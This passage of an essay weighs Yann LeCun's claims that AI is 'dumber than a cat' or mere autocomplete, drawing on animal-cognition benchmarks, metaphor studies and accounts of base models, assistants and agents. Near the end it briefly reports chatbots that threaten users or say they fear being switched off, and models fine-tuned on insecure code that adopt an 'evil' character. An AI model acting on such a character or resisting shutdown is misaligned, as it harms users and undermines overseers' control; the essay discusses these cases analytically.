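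The arithmetic is fine, but bytes measure how much space a recording takes up, not how much anyone can learn from it. By LeCun's method, an hour spent staring at the ceiling comes to 7.2 billion bytes, as much as 24,000 novels of 100,000 words each. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as what reached it a moment earlier. LeCun accepts that video is redundant, but argued at the RAISE Summit that it is still dense with information about how the world works, which is plausible. But if 99 per cent of the visual data is repetition, the child has received about a hundredth as much as the model. Nobody has shown how much of the visual data should be discounted, and text on the internet is repetitive too.

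The content of the data matters as well as the amount. Vitale Shreve and Udell describe a classic 1970 experiment in which researchers raised kittens in surroundings painted with only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens later couldn't detect lines in the orientation they had never seen, even though they had received plenty of bytes. This result helps LeCun, who thinks text has a similar gap. It also suggests that he would do better to argue from what text leaves out than from how many bytes each source contains.

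People who are blind from birth are the hardest case for the calculation. They receive no visual data, yet they grow up with ordinary common sense about objects, space and cause and effect, so a child doesn't need 10¹⁴ bytes of vision to understand the world. LeCun could reply that blind children still touch things, move around and hear what happens when something falls, while a model that reads only text does none of that. That is true, but he would be giving up the claim about volume and arguing instead that acting in the world matters, which a child can do while receiving far less data.

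The calculation also fits badly with cats, his favourite comparison. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues note that meat-eating animals like cats are typically inactive for more than 12 hours a day. A six-month-old cat has therefore been active for less than 2,200 hours, about a seventh of the child's total, and it can already jump, stalk and find its way around a house. Evolution must have built much of that ability into the structure of its brain before it opened its eyes. A language model starts from random weights and learns everything from its training data, so the two totals don't measure the same kind of learning.

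### Why there is no single ladder

LeCun's view that AI must reach the level of cats and dogs before that of humans suggests a single scale of intelligence, with rats below cats and cats below people. Something like that scale exists for some abilities. On object permanence, a cat that passes the easy tests and fails the hard one ranks below a two-year-old child. Forman and colleagues cite a disputed view that great apes are the only animals with compelling evidence of passing the hard one. But a cat can land on a narrow shelf that a two-year-old would fall off. To rank the two overall, someone would have to decide how much balance counts against inference, and no experiment can decide that.

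Machines fit on the ladder even less well. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at board games and intelligence tests long before they could see and move about like a one-year-old, which became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that animals have been seeing, balancing and grabbing for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that these skills seem effortless. Algebra is recent, and people find it hard because their brains didn't evolve for it. An engineer has no reason to find the old skills easier to build into a machine than the new ones.

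LeCun makes the same point when he says that the tasks humans find trivial are the hardest for machines. It's a good observation, but it undermines his ladder. If a machine can pass the bar exam before it can load a dishwasher, it can acquire other human skills before it reaches the level of a cat. LeCun can define human-level AI as AI that does everything people do, including finding its way around a kitchen. Such an AI would need the cat's abilities, but the definition doesn't require it to acquire them first.

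Researchers have found uneven abilities in recent models too. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) describes 660 experiments on 15 models that handle both images and text, with tasks based partly on animal research. Almost all the models performed close to chance at telling one path of motion from another, and they tended to judge that blue objects moved faster than green ones. The models were from the generation of OpenAI's o3, so the result is more than a year old, but some of them were doing well in mathematics at the time.

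*CogGym* (2026), a more recent and larger comparison, tested 50 language models against people instead of animals. It gave the models 258 published experiments on human common-sense reasoning, converted into a standard format, and scored how well each model's answers predicted people's answers. The score, R², is 1 if the predictions account for all the variation and 0 if they account for none. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments presented as text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. Using half of the human participants to predict the other half gave 0.92 to 0.95. Newer and larger models did better, but the gains were considerably slower than in mathematics and coding.

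*CogGym* measures how closely models resemble people, so a model loses marks if it avoids a mistake that people share. Still, the slow improvement somewhat supports LeCun's view that common sense is a separate problem from symbols. It also makes a single score for intelligence hard to justify, because a model's rank would depend on how many questions were about code.

### Language models in the animal laboratory

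Researchers can give machines and animals the same tasks instead of ranking them by impression. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) calls for this, with experiments that keep researchers from overstating or underplaying what AI systems can do. The best-known attempt is Animal-AI, a 3D computer game that turns laboratory tests for animals into tasks for software. The player is a ball in a walled arena 40 times as wide as itself. Green and yellow balls add points, red balls and red zones subtract points and end the game, and the score also falls over time.

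The tasks come in ten levels. In the first, the player only has to reach the food. The third adds walls, ramps and tunnels. The eighth tests whether the player acts as if objects still exist when they are out of view, and the tenth requires it to use objects as tools. More than 60 teams entered programs in a 2019 competition, and the organisers then released all 900 tasks.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, were the first to put language models into the Animal-AI environment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 tasks, four from each level, that 59 children aged six to ten had already done. At each step the model received a picture of what the player could see and wrote commands to move forwards or turn by a given amount. It could also write out its reasoning. Each model tried every task three times.

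The models managed some tasks in the first two levels but scored close to zero in most later levels. The children did clearly better throughout. None of the models beat the ten best programs from the 2019 competition, which, unlike the language models, had trained in the game. Mecattaf and colleagues then showed the models a worked example, much as the children had watched a two-minute video, but it made no notable difference overall.

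Some of the failures had little to do with physical common sense. The models got one picture after each set of commands, so a model that turned 180 degrees could miss food at 90 degrees. They often narrowly missed a ball because they couldn't correct their course while moving, as the children could. To save money, the experimenters also stopped each attempt after 30 sets of commands. Mecattaf and colleagues admit that the difficulty of steering may have outweighed the difficulty of the problem. The models date from the middle of 2024, and no cats took part, so the result supports ranking those models below children in this game but doesn't show how they compare with cats.

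*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested much newer models and compared them with laboratory rodents. It recreated nine classic experiments as maps made of typed characters. In one, the Morris water maze, a rodent swims around a pool until it finds a hidden platform. In another, the radial arm maze, it has to collect food from four of eight corridors without re-entering one it has already visited. The models got general advice about following rewards but no explanation of any particular task, so they had to discover the goal by trial and error. They could keep notes of up to 500 characters.

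Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trials on average, compared with 78.9 per cent for rodents. Three other recent models also beat the rodents. The smaller models that Bugaud ran on his own hardware did worse. The best of them reached 68 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random moves. The contrast was sharpest in the radial arm maze, where rodents succeed in about 70 per cent of trials, the best smaller model succeeded in 10 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all of them. That task requires keeping track of past choices, so the result is evidence against the claim that language models have no working memory at all.

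It doesn't follow that the model is smarter than a rat. Bugaud derived the rodent figures from published studies that used different procedures and scoring methods, and he calls them approximate. His headline scores also favour the models. Each recent model (except GPT-4.1, which made fewer attempts) tried every task ten times in each of three display styles, and Bugaud kept only the best style for each task, an advantage the rodents didn't have. If a model's true success rate were 80 per cent in all three styles and the trials were independent, picking the best style would give an average score of about 90 per cent.

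The maps also remove most of what makes the tasks hard for an animal. A rat in the water maze has to use landmarks around the room to work out where it is while swimming. In the default display, the model sees the whole pool from above, with a symbol marking the hidden platform. Bugaud found that a simple program that looks for the symbol and walks to it succeeds every time.

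## Who else uses such images, and do they sway people?

Engineers used language models for something like autocomplete long before anyone used the word to belittle a chatbot. Warden (2024) explains in *The Long, Strange Journey of Language Models* that for decades a language model was one component of a larger system. Its job was to predict which words were likely to come next. After "Move it over", for example, it might predict "to", "there" or "more". That helps with speech recognition, because "there" and "their" sound the same, and a system that picks the likelier word after "Move it over" will usually write the right one. Warden calls this job "very similar to autocomplete" to explain it, without meaning it as a criticism.

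### From phone keyboards to "spicy autocomplete"

Phone keyboards brought the same idea to the public by suggesting the next word as people typed, and programmers' editors had long offered to finish the name of a function. By 2022 language models were doing this on a bigger scale. *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes models that could generate code to solve problems stated in ordinary English, and notes that companies were already selling the technology in GitHub Copilot, an add-on for a programmer's editor. Copilot completed code that the programmer had started, so "autocomplete" described it fairly accurately.

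Teachers found the comparison to autocomplete useful when chatbots became popular. In The Bullshit Machines, an online course by Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, students finish a sentence about a horse and a cow that have eaten their fill of grass and are returning home to the ___. Most people say "barn", and so does ChatGPT. Bergstrom and West conclude that language models are "fundamentally" autocomplete systems like the one on a phone, though vastly more powerful. They leave open how much a predictor has to understand to predict well. Geoffrey Hinton thinks it has to understand a lot.

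The adjectives came from people who wanted to play down the models. In The Cleverest's *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023), one blogger conceded that language models might one day lead to more general AI, but wrote that "now, in 2023" they were basically just spicy autocomplete. The post is about GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and its author says he doesn't have the time or energy to argue the point. Like Bender and Maudlin, he had a low opinion of the models but was also quite alarmed by them. He thought text generators could threaten democracy by producing highly targeted misinformation.

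Ordinary users had the idea too. When researchers asked thousands of Americans in 2023 and 2024 what AI was like, one of them wrote, "Its a computer predicting the next word It has no understanding".

LeCun's version, in October 2024, doesn't contain the word "autocomplete", and the phrase "really just predicting the next word" is Mims's paraphrase in the Journal profile. The direct quotation that follows it, which Clark reprints, makes a different point: "You can manipulate language and not be smart". LeCun says people are used to assuming that anyone who speaks fluently is intelligent, and that the models show this assumption is wrong. Clark, who writes about design, concluded that designers should use language models to run interfaces and conversations, and treat their output as signals, not facts.

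Not everyone considers "autocomplete" an insult. Mealey, in *Autocomplete is enough of a miracle*, compares it to spellcheck, which he calls a "cognitive prosthetic" that lets people communicate whatever their schooling or disability. He considers a tool that predicts what someone is about to say one of the most useful inventions there is. He describes the technology the same way as the blogger who called it "spicy autocomplete", but unlike the blogger, he is impressed by it.

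### Toasters, cats and PhDs

The investor Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compared AI to a toaster in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In the passage quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that AI doesn't want anything, has no goals and doesn't want to kill you, because it isn't alive. He added that it is a machine and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will".

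Andreessen (2023) compares AI to a toaster to classify it as something people own and control, with no purposes of its own. The comparison isn't a judgment of how capable AI is. In the same essay he promised that AI could make everything we care about better, and Fortune reports his view that it may be the most powerful technology ever invented.

The sentence lumps together being alive, having goals and wanting to kill, but these are separate properties. A chess program isn't alive, but an opponent does well to assume that it is trying to win. Fudzilla's *AI does not want to kill you claims venture capitalist* (2023) replied with a joke about a toaster that had nearly burnt the house down, which illustrates that a machine can do damage without wanting anything.

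Andreessen meant the 7,000-word essay to calm people down. According to AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he felt compelled to write it because the world was "hysterically freaking out", and he took the message to several well-known podcasts. His firm, a16z, re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a recorded conversation about the essay, in January 2026.

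Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, compared AI to a cat when he spoke with Tony Blair at the Future of Britain Conference in July 2024. Asked about progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can, he said, "We're still not even at cat intelligence yet, as a general system," according to Tom's Hardware's *Current AIs only have the IQ level of a cat*. That headline is slightly wrong, because he put AI below a cat, and TMTPost's *Current AI Only Have the IQ Level of a Cat* (2024) repeated the mistake.

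The last four words of Hassabis's sentence are an important qualification. He meant that no single system had a cat's range of abilities. He can't have meant that AI was worse than a cat at everything, because DeepMind had already built programs that beat the best human players at Go and predicted the shapes of proteins. LeCun's post two months earlier had no such qualification.

By the following year Hassabis was comparing AI with people who have PhDs. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and called it PhD-level, he replied on a podcast that today's systems are "not PhD intelligences", Analytics India Magazine reports. He agreed that they had some PhD-level abilities, but said a chatbot could still get school mathematics or simple counting wrong if somebody phrased the question a certain way. He thought AGI was five to ten years off, because systems still couldn't keep learning after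 training and lacked intuitive reasoning.

That is still a deflationary image, but it is a much more generous one. In a little over a year he had gone from saying that AI wasn't as good as a cat to saying that it wasn't as good as somebody with a doctorate, at least not across the board. In May 2026 he gave a shorter timetable. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports his prediction that AGI could arrive in four years or even sooner, along with his remark that humanity is standing in the "foothills of the singularity". (The singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast to predict.)

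Hassabis also never drew Andreessen's conclusion. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried at a Stanford event about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and called for "smart regulation" quick enough to keep up with them. He could believe in 2024 that AI was below a cat and still worry about where it was going, because he expected it to improve. Ranking AI below a cat describes it only on a particular date, so a speaker who uses the ranking to reassure people about the future also needs a reason to think that AI will stay at that level. LeCun's reason is his argument that text-trained models are missing something basic.

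### What the speakers stand to gain

Each of these men has a stake in what people believe about AI. LeCun made most of his cat remarks while he worked for Meta, which released its models more openly than its rivals, though critics said they weren't fully open source. Openness makes a company vulnerable to safety rules. If a regulator decides a model is dangerous, a company that runs it on its own computers can switch it off, but a company that has published the weights can't get them back. The case for restricting publication is weaker if AI seems less dangerous.

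LeCun defended open models on principle as well. According to ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?*, he has argued that openness is the only way to keep AI safe, and he took part in an open letter to President Biden warning against leaving AI "under the control of a select few corporate entities". Since leaving Meta, he has instead had an interest in the success of AMI Labs.

Andreessen's interest is more direct. His firm, a16z, backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to a count by The Information cited in TIME. The newsletter Disconnect was scathing about his essay. It noted that a16z had been one of the biggest boosters of cryptocurrency, and it treated AI as the story that replaced crypto after that market collapsed.

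LeCun, in turn, has called warnings of catastrophe "fear mongering" intended to bring about "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to police them. When the British government planned a 2023 summit on AI's most extreme risks, he joked that the prime minister had caught "Existential Fatalistic Risk from AI Delusion disease", or EFRAID.

A section of Andreessen's essay borrows the phrase "Baptists and Bootleggers" from the economics of regulation. Baptists supported bans on alcohol out of conviction, bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal drink, and both groups helped bring the bans about. Andreessen casts people who sincerely worry about AI as the Baptists, and companies that would profit if expensive rules kept smaller competitors out as the bootleggers. Others suspect the laboratories of plain advertising, since a company that warns its product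 may be dangerously powerful is also telling customers that it's powerful. Hassabis's forecast at Stanford, which works as both a warning and a sales pitch, was that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster.

I think these suspicions are reasonable, but people often stretch them too far. PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* said in its headline that LeCun's "complete B.S." was the attitude to expect from a company with so much "skin in the AI game". That stake may explain why a Meta executive would say that AI is safe, but it doesn't explain well why he would say that it's dumber than a cat, since that is an odd way to sell AI.

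A motive weakens testimony but doesn't turn it into evidence for the opposite. Suppose a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and an expert with nothing at stake would make it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. When she makes it, the probability that it's true rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80 per cent. Suppose another expert profits from the claim and would make it 90 per cent of the time either way. When he makes it, the probability stays at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50 per cent. His testimony would count against the claim only if he were more likely to make it when it was false, and a financial interest doesn't usually have that effect.

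Andreessen's firm gains if people believe that AI won't turn on anyone, and on his account the big laboratories gain if people believe that it might. A motive can't be enough to refute a claim, because then both of these claims would be false, and one of them must be true.

A motive gives readers a reason to check a claim and some idea of where to look. LeCun has most reason to play down the things language models have done that they shouldn't be able to do under his theory, so those are the things to check. When a laboratory announces a dangerous ability, the thing to check is whether outside testers find the same. The arguments don't depend on who makes them. Anyone can check the arithmetic in LeCun's example of the falling pen, however much AMI Labs is worth.

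### Can a metaphor change people's minds?

People on both sides of the argument about these images tend to assume that the images sway opinion. The best-known evidence that metaphors can do so is a 2011 study by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, who gave people a short account of rising crime in a city. The account described crime as either a beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it. Those who read about a virus were more inclined to favour social reform over punishment. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as a reason to examine the metaphors people use for AI.

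The result is less secure than its fame suggests. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment with some additions, including a version of the text without any metaphor, and found that the metaphor had no effect. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky defended their finding in later work, so the dispute isn't settled, but evidently not every vivid comparison produces the effect.

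Recent research on AI has had similar results. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles. The articles came in pairs. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Other participants read similar pairs about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. The study had 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

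They measured thirteen outcomes, including who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. With both technologies combined, the data favoured "no difference" on twelve outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the data favoured no difference on only seven, and were inconclusive on the question about losing control, the closest to the risk concern.

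Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues conclude that substance may matter more than style. The data were inconclusive on whether the warnings changed participants' views about losing control of AI. The researchers also compared this group's answers only with its answers before reading, not with those of people who read the neutral articles, so some of the change might have come from answering similar questions twice.

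Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the autocomplete image in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they showed people with little technical knowledge one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. The "machines" video explained that language models "simply predict what word comes next", using the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", which a model might finish with "beach". The "tools" video covered what the models are good for, and the "companions" video called them social and intelligent beings.

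The 470 participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from reasoning to feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companions video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machines video had no detectable effect, although ratings for cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall, averaging 4.60 across all groups.

So telling people that a language model just predicts words didn't make them think it had less of a mind. Critics use that explanation to play down the technology, but it seems to have made people more comfortable with it. Those who had seen the machines video were more positive about language models than those who had seen nothing (4.98 against 4.48 out of 7), and more confident that they could get one to do what they wanted.

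In August 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 604 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. One, for instance, said that divers could visit a sunken city and then that the authorities had banned diving there. Overall, the videos made no difference to how often people went along with Theta. But those who had seen the machines video accepted 57 per cent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62 per cent across all groups. That caution is sensible, although half of the self-contradictory answers were, by design, right.

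A belittling comparison can also backfire by lowering expectations. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 260 people to plan a holiday with what they believed was an AI agent. The experimenters described the agent to some participants with a metaphor that suggests low competence, such as a toddler, and to others with one that suggests high competence, such as a shrewd executive. The replies came from a person who didn't know which description each participant had been given. The help was equally good, but people who expected little found the agent more usable and were keener to use it again. In a third experiment, however, newcomers preferred to try agents that sounded capable.

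If the same thing happens with chatbots, people who have heard that AI is dumber than a cat may be more impressed than most when they first use one. But Khadpe and colleagues studied how people rate a particular assistant, and they did so two years before ChatGPT. Opinions about the dangers of AI in general may not follow the same pattern.

Cheng and colleagues asked people for their own metaphors for AI, collecting nearly 12,000 usable answers from Americans from May 2023 to August 2024. People most often compared AI to tools and brains, at about 10 per cent each, followed by search engines at 9 per cent. Only 2 per cent chose an animal. Over that time the metaphors became warmer and more human-like, while the competence they implied fell by 8 per cent.

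Cheng and colleagues found that people who called AI a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Demographics and use of AI tools explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their tone raised this to 21 per cent. This doesn't show that the metaphors changed anyone's attitude, because somebody who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief.

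None of these experiments used LeCun's cat or the word "autocomplete", so we still don't know how far either image sways people. A direct test would give two groups the same facts about AI, add the comparison for only one group, and ask both groups two separate questions, how capable AI is and how dangerous it is. A comparison could change one answer without changing the other. Some survey respondents who compared AI to an animal had danger in mind. One thought of a dog that might suddenly bite, and another of a tame wolf.

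## Do the images describe the network, the assistant or the agent?

Cheng and colleagues didn't specify which AI they meant when they asked Americans for metaphors, and people who compare AI to a cat or to autocomplete usually don't either. "AI" could mean a file on a disk, a network that continues text, a chatbot, or a system that works for hours without help. The table applies four common claims to each of these.

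| | "It is autocomplete" | "It has no persistent memory" | "It cannot plan" | "It is dumber than a cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | False: a file completes nothing until a computer runs it | False of the training text, true of anything newer | True, but only because a file does nothing | Empty: a file has no behaviour to rank |
| Base model | True: it continues whatever text it gets | True of new information, which it has only while the text is in front of it | False in the strict form: it sometimes settles on a word in advance | Hard to test: it only continues text |
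| Assistant | True of each step, but its later training rewarded good answers, not likely ones | True of the weights, false of products that store notes about users | False: it can also write out a plan before answering | True of moving about, false of most work done in words |
| Agent | True of each call to the model, false of the whole system, which acts and gets results back | False if it keeps notes, though its weights stay the same | False: it can draw up plans, try them and drop them | Depends on the task, but this is the fairest match for a cat |

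### The stored weights

When a company publishes an open model, people download a file of weights. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes a language model as a function *p_θ*, and the file contains *θ*, the numbers that determine which function it is. A computer has to load these numbers and calculate with them to produce any output, so the file alone can't complete a sentence, make a plan or do worse than a cat at a task.

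The claim about memory is different, because the weights are the most lasting memory in the system. Lin calls this parametric memory and describes it as a lossy, biased compression of the training data. But it contains nothing from after training. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagine a model whose weights date from before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. If it can't look anything up or find out the date, it may well name France, the 2018 winners, as champions. A user can correct it, but it will make the same mistake in the next conversation.

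### The base model

"Autocomplete" fits a base model best. In an article in The Argument, Kelsey Piper gave GPT-2 a question about the president in 1880, and it continued the sentence instead of answering. When she told it to say something incredibly racist, it neither obeyed nor refused, but continued the text as though it came from the middle of somebody's complaint about politics.

A bare question puts a base model at a disadvantage, though. Shanahan and colleagues explain how to turn one into a chatbot without any post-training. The software starts the text with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, then alternates the user's messages with the model's. The most plausible continuation is a helpful answer. GPT-2 may be too weak to get the president right even with this script, but a stronger base model often would. It would still be autocomplete, because it would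 be continuing a script in which one character knows the answers.

"It cannot plan" is too strong even for a base model. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) test for planning by finding a signal inside the network that represents a word the model hasn't written yet, then suppressing it. If the next word changes, the words in between change and the later word never appears, they count the model as having planned. They tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, as it wrote short programs. One program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair, which Python numbers 1 because it counts from 0. The signal for "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed the signal, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test.

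That was the post-trained version of Gemma. The base version also planned, but less well. On tasks that the post-trained version could solve, the base version correctly handled the parts that needed no planning but did worse on the parts that needed it. Nainani and colleagues conclude that post-training refined an ability the base model already had.

The planning was patchy and short-range. Given a line of verse about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, Gemma ended the next line with "habit", with no sign that it had chosen the word in advance. In an earlier experiment on a similar prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the line. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and found that this kind of planning increases with size, but that even large models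 seldom plan far ahead when they complete rhymes. LeCun means much more than this by planning.

### The assistant

Piper argues that it is false to say ChatGPT writes by guessing the next word. She says next-token training is only the first step, and almost all of the intelligent behaviour we see comes from the work engineers do afterwards. She points out that an assistant can write text that is very surprising in its context when asked, which seems odd for a machine that can only produce the most likely next token.

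One of Piper's readers commented that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production. According to this reader, post-training shifts the probabilities, the company's hidden instructions shift them further, and almost all the information was already in the base model. The reader is right that the system still produces text one token at a time after post-training. The reader can also answer Piper's example, since surprising text is likely to follow a request for surprising text.

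But any process that produces text fits this description. The probability of a text *w₁ … w_n* always equals *P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_n | w₁ … w_{n−1})*, where each factor is the probability of one token given those before it. We could describe a novelist at a keyboard in the same way. So we can't tell how good a system's tokens will be just from knowing that it outputs them one at a time.

The word "shifts" is also vague about what changes. The network's first training penalises it for failing to predict what somebody wrote. Suppose one in ten people who write down the answer to 17 × 24 get it wrong. A perfect predictor of their writing would give the wrong answers a combined probability of 10 per cent. If engineers then reward the network only for writing 408, that probability falls towards zero, and the network gets worse at predicting what people write and better at arithmetic. Its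 output still has the form of a prediction, but the network is no longer forecasting anybody's text.

The reader has a better case than Piper allows about where the ability comes from. The Gemma result and the scripted chatbot both suggest that much of it is already in the base model. But Gemma-2-2B is a small model from 2024, and companies have post-trained later models much more heavily. Neither side has much evidence for its "almost all". Whether a system that learned by predicting can understand anything is a separate question.

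Some of an assistant's behaviour comes from the software around the network. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights. In the official app, filters on the company's servers can interrupt or overwrite replies about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Some of the censorship is also in the weights, and outside groups have retrained the model to answer questions on these subjects while keeping its ability to reason. Someone who complains that "DeepSeek" won't discuss Tiananmen may be describing the weights, the filters or both.

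The network and the product built on it also differ in memory. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a user playing twenty questions with a chatbot that says it has thought of an object. The chatbot hasn't chosen one. It only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user asks it to generate the final reply again, it will sometimes name a different object. They note that this is easy to fix, because the system can write the object down in text the user doesn't see. Many products also keep a file of facts about each user and insert some of them into later conversations, so the product learns about the user even though the network doesn't.

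### How a tool loop turns prediction into action

Lin explains that once engineers put a model in a loop with tools, next-token prediction can work as a policy over actions. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is the context *c*, all the text the model has as input, and an action is a string of tokens *t₁ … t_k* that the software treats as a command. The action's probability is the product of its token probabilities, *p(t₁ | c) × p(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × p(t_k | c, t₁ … t_{k−1})*.

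Suppose a user asks when the next train to Leeds leaves. The model could continue with a made-up time, such as 9:15, or with a command to look up the timetable. If that command has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.98, the system looks up the timetable about 84 per cent of the time. The software runs the search and adds the result to the context. If the timetable lists the train at 9:42, that time is now the likely continuation, and the answer is probably right.

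The network still predicts the next token when it runs as part of an agent, but the system no longer resembles the autocomplete on a phone. A phone user accepts or rejects each suggestion, whereas an agent's software runs the commands the network writes, often without anyone checking them first. A bad guess can therefore delete a file, which is more serious than a wrong word in a text message that takes a second to fix.

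Tools can also change what the same network achieves. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while language models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Liu, who calls everything around the model the harness, gives examples from mathematics. In one, GPT-5.5 Pro in its ordinary web interface produced a wrong proof of a result about algebraic groups, while a system called Rethlas, running GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. This isn't a clean test of a model with and without a harness, because Liu helps build such systems and chose the examples, and the web interface is itself a harness. But it does show that we can learn little about what a system can do from the name of its model.

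Rethlas makes it hard to maintain that an agent has no memory or can't plan. One part writes a proof and another checks it without seeing how the first arrived at it. The system keeps notes on failed attempts and searches them later. When a problem is hard, it finds several ways to break it into smaller problems and tries them in parallel. If they all fail, it looks for what the failures had in common and uses that in the next round. This is closer to LeCun's kind of planning, except that his planner would predict the results of its actions before taking any, while Rethlas tries its plans out. That is safe in mathematics because a failed proof does no damage.

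Part of the planning belongs to the people who wrote the harness, since Rethlas gives its model written instructions for proposing plans and learning from failures. But Liu observes that detailed instructions tend to become unnecessary as models improve, and the designers of a later system, Pharos, removed several such components. How far agents get on long tasks has to be measured.

### A cat is a whole animal

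A cat's brain, memories, habits and body all belong to one animal, so readers don't need to ask which part of the cat LeCun means. But he has compared cats with different things in AI. His calculation about neurons and parameters compared a cat's brain with a model's stored weights, while his February 2023 remark about common sense compared the whole animal with language models.

The mismatch matters most for learning. Engineers usually freeze a model's weights after training, whereas an animal has no separate training period. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, in Astral Codex Ten, describes predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report next and adjusts its synapses to predict better. When a cat burns its paw on a stove, its brain changes. After a mistake, an agent with frozen weights can write a warning in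 a file, which the software can add to the context next time.

The cat and the agent will both avoid the stove, but the agent's note works only if the software retrieves it. Notes also suit facts better than skills. For example, a written description of how to land on a narrow shelf would do little to teach the skill.

It isn't obvious which part of an animal's history corresponds to training. Alexander compares the AI companies to evolution, and next-token training to the learning an animal does in its lifetime. On that view, a model in use is like an animal that stopped learning when it grew up. We could instead compare training to evolution, since both are over before the system meets its particular circumstances, and the context to experience. Shanahan and colleagues describe how a model given a few examples of a pattern in its prompt will often continue it, with no change to its weights.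 This is a kind of learning, but it doesn't last. On either view, the model can't keep learning throughout its life and retain what it learns, as a cat can.

The frozen weights have advantages too. A company can copy one agent's notes to a thousand others overnight, while a cat can't share what it knows this way. Companies also train new models, sometimes on records of earlier conversations, and put them into the same product. ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2022, although use didn't change the weights of any single version.

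A comparison with a cat is fairest when the AI is an agent and both can attempt the task. Bugaud's maze tests came close to this, using rodents instead of cats. The models acted in a loop and could keep notes, so the systems that beat the rodents were small agents rather than bare networks.

### What is a user talking to?

In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues compared a chatbot to an actor in improvised theatre. They describe the base model, with the software that picks its tokens, as a simulator that can produce any number of characters. On this view, a chatbot that threatens a user or says it fears being switched off is playing a character who would say such things, and there is no "true authentic voice" with its own agenda behind the character.

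If that is right, a judgment of a chatbot's intelligence applies partly to the character. The same network can play an expert or a fool, depending on its instructions, so one silly answer doesn't show the limit of what the network can do. But a character can't be better at chess than the network playing the character, so reliably good performance is evidence of the network's ability.

They say that their account is about base models, and that post-training might blur the line between the simulator and its characters. It probably has. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, note that companies now train a model to play one helpful assistant by default, and that Anthropic does this with a written description of a character and its values. Researchers have also found directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. When they trained models on a narrow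 task such as writing insecure code, the models took on a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. The assistant's character is therefore partly in the network's weights, as well as in the text the network is given.

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, took up the question in 2025. In the abstract for his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he calls the systems people talk to quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have real beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin describe how he goes through the candidates for what people are talking to.

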